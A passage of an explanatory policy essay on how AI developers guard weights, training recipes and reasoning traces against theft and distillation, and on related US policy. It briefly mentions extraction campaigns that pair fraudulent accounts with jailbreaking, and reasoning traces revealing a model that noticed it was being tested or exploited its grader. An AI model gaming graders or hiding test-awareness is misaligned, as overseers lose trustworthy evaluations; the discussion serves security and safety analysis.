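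Brundage gives up on protecting most algorithmic secrets because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Weights are more like the private keys that secure internet commerce. Billions of people rely on those keys, but hardly anyone needs direct access to them. The goal is to make stealing weights cost more than training a similar model. Governments could help by paying for confidential computing and for public designs that let staff use and adapt a model without being able to copy it.

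This is a sensible way to choose a first project, but it may undervalue recipes. Brundage argues that algorithmic secrets matter only when someone uses them on computing hardware, which governments can control more easily. That is reassuring about a rival with few chips, but much less so about one with plenty, which gains the most from a stolen recipe. Brundage also accepts that some secrets deserve protection for a while.

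There is little direct evidence on how well weight security works. The two well-known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and an older Mistral model, both began with outsiders who had received copies legitimately, so better protection of the companies' own servers would not have prevented either.

### Compartmentalisation

The central idea of the 2026 study is to divide secrets among separate groups. This limits what a spy, a hacked account or a talkative employee can expose, and an attacker needs another operation for each additional compartment. It also makes a departing employee less valuable to a competitor, since few people would know a complete recipe.

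Compartments don't protect anything outsiders can see, such as the fact that a model reasons at length, and they don't prevent distillation. They also don't cover the people at the top, who need to know enough about every group's work to decide what to train next.

AI assistants may be a larger gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal one team's methods to another, and at level 4 they would ban assistants that run outside the company's own systems. A developer whose model writes most of its code, as Anthropic's does, would have to divide up the model's access as carefully as people's, and would lose some of the benefit of a tool with access to the whole system.

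Nobody has published a trial of compartments at an AI developer. Even a simple comparison would help, such as how long two similar teams took to solve comparable problems before and after one of them adopted level 3.

### Publishing less and hiding the reasoning

A developer that stops publishing denies its rivals descriptions of its ideas and confirmation that they work at scale. The GPT-3 and DeepSeek cases suggest that this usually delays rivals by months, though perhaps by much longer for a training trick that leaves no visible trace. The main harms are to science and to recruitment, because good researchers like to publish.

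Hiding reasoning traces removes the text that a student model can learn most from, while customers still get the final answers. Nobody has measured the benefit cleanly, and it is probably limited to abilities that open models with visible traces lack. The protection is also incomplete. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* describes campaigns that combine proxy accounts with jailbreaking, and Google has reported prompts designed to extract traces.

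### Customer checks, monitoring and limited release

Identity checks and monitoring are the main defences against distillation, and they also help to catch criminals. RAND's level 3 measures include a limit on how often one account can query a model. According to The Next Web, the three campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for their 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. A programmer with a coding agent could make that many in a few days, so any limit strict enough to stop those campaigns would have been too strict for ordinary customers to tolerate.

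Developers therefore have to spot accounts that act together. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's accounts before the resulting model came out, so monitoring can at least give early warning. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported rose roughly twelvefold between February and September. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the checks didn't end the practice. Brundage doubts that a developer can do much about distillation without making its product less useful.

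Limited release is more thorough because a rival can't copy answers it never sees. It protects both the outputs and whatever the model's behaviour reveals about its design. But the developer loses sales, and honest users, including people who defend computer networks, go without the best tools. Zhipu quickly matched Mythos Preview, which suggests that limited release may also achieve little unless other leading developers restrict their models too.

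### Vendors and staff

Vendor controls cover purchased data and any plans that a specification reveals. The RAND measures include checking suppliers' security, auditing outside software and refusing automatic updates to it. Refusing automatic updates might have helped in the LiteLLM attack that reached Mercor. At level 5, a developer would also use different suppliers for different compartments. These measures don't stop a vendor from selling the same training environment to a competitor. To prevent that, a developer has to buy exclusive rights or build the environment itself, and both are expensive.

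Confidentiality agreements and exit procedures are cheap, and RAND expects structured exits from security level 2 upwards. They give a developer a chance to recover files and remind staff of their obligations, but they do little to stop people from taking their judgement and experience to a rival. Non-competes protect more than these measures do, but only where courts enforce them. Generous pay may be the most effective term of employment, though it only works on people who want to stay.

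The stricter personnel measures have drawbacks beyond spending on salaries. At level 4, staff would have to report some personal relationships and get approval for publications and foreign travel. Watching employees this closely can also discourage them from reporting danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, before any of the heavy surveillance, which seems the right order.

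### What developers choose to hide

Developers know better than any panel which information would help a competitor, so what they keep secret is useful evidence. OpenAI withheld the details of o1's post-training, and DeepSeek withheld some of R1's even though it released the weights, so both companies evidently thought those details were valuable.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because developers also have other reasons to hide or release things. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that American AI companies face several lawsuits over the use of people's work in training. A company that publishes its dataset might give the plaintiffs evidence. A company trying to catch up can win users by giving away its weights. What a developer hides therefore depends on what it would lose through secrecy as well as on what a rival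 could learn.

Anthropic's redactions from METR's November 2026 assessment are better evidence, because the company said the removed passages could accelerate other developers. The passages did not include weights or a working codebase, so Anthropic must believe that a competitor could gain something from a written description alone.

The following month, Kaplan published an upper limit on the compute used for most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic apparently sees little harm in revealing how efficient its methods are, as long as the methods themselves stay secret. This is a belief rather than a measurement, and a cautious company will tend to redact too much, because a leak harms the company while redactions mostly hurt outsiders.

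### American policy on distillation

The White House issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web, the memorandum commits the government to share intelligence about the campaigns with American developers and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) adds that officials will help the industry detect unauthorised extraction.

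In the memorandum, Kratsios said that distilled copies don't match the full capabilities of American AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Most of the experimental evidence agrees with this.

NSTM-4 does not specify penalties, but a bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create some. According to PolicySoup's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, the State and Commerce Departments would identify foreign actors that extract capabilities from closed American models, publish a list of them, share good defensive practice with companies, and consider export controls and sanctions. The first names could appear within 210 days of the bill becoming law, and the president could freeze the listed companies' American property, according to LegisLetter's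 *H.R. 8283*. The official cost estimate, CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), puts spending at about $35 million up to 2031.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). It has not become law, and Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson points out that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

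That definition is also the main worry about H.R. 8283. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports objections that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, private contracts that the company can change at any time. Critics would prefer a test that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the list might otherwise depend on claims by the companies that benefit from it. The dubious list of models in the September statement by the NSA, CISA and FBI suggests that this request is reasonable.

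A listing would probably hurt an accused developer more by restricting its chip supply than by blocking its access to a model's answers, since the campaigns already relied on false accounts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government should explicitly link the two problems and add accountability mechanisms to NSTM-4. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) expects export controls and similar tools to delay AI's spread but doubts that they can contain it permanently.

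In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the government to go much further and treat the security of leading developers as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. This fits RAND's finding that companies can't reach the highest security levels alone. Brundage also wants public money for security, but for shared tools that reduce its cost. Brundage's warnings about clearances and lost staff would apply to any government that imposed level 5 on a whole company.

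### What secrecy costs safety research

Congressman George Whitesides, a sponsor of the October bill, says that each month China is delayed gives another month to build safeguards. This is the best safety argument for secrecy, but secrecy also makes some of those safeguards harder to build.

Researchers outside a company learn about a model's faults partly from how the company trained it. If a developer hides which models it distilled, nobody outside can check whether the new model picked up bad tendencies from a teacher, as some of Tang and Yen's student models did. Hiding a model's reasoning trace causes a similar problem. The trace can show that the model identified that it was being tested, or that it exploited the grader to get its answer, and researchers who see only the final answer may miss both.

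Monitoring for distillation can also hinder safety testing. A safety tester sends thousands of systematic questions, tries jailbreaks and may use many accounts, which looks much like an extraction campaign. The critics of H.R. 8283 want explicit protection for safety research and open-source development for similar reasons.

Confidential access is a partial remedy. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later removed and could judge it on the public's behalf. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and few organisations get such access. Academics, who find many of the problems, mostly have to make do with open models.

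Strict compartments inside a company could keep safety staff from information they need. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may have to compare the training data, the reward design and the model's behaviour, but under level 5 these might be in three compartments with no staff in common. A developer could exempt a small safety team, but its members would then know more secrets than almost anyone else, making them the most valuable people for a spy to recruit.

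Some methods also improve both capability and safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Anyone who stole the technique before it was published could have made every later model more useful and better at doing what people wanted. Keeping it secret would have denied competitors the gain in capability, but it would also have denied their users the gain in safety.
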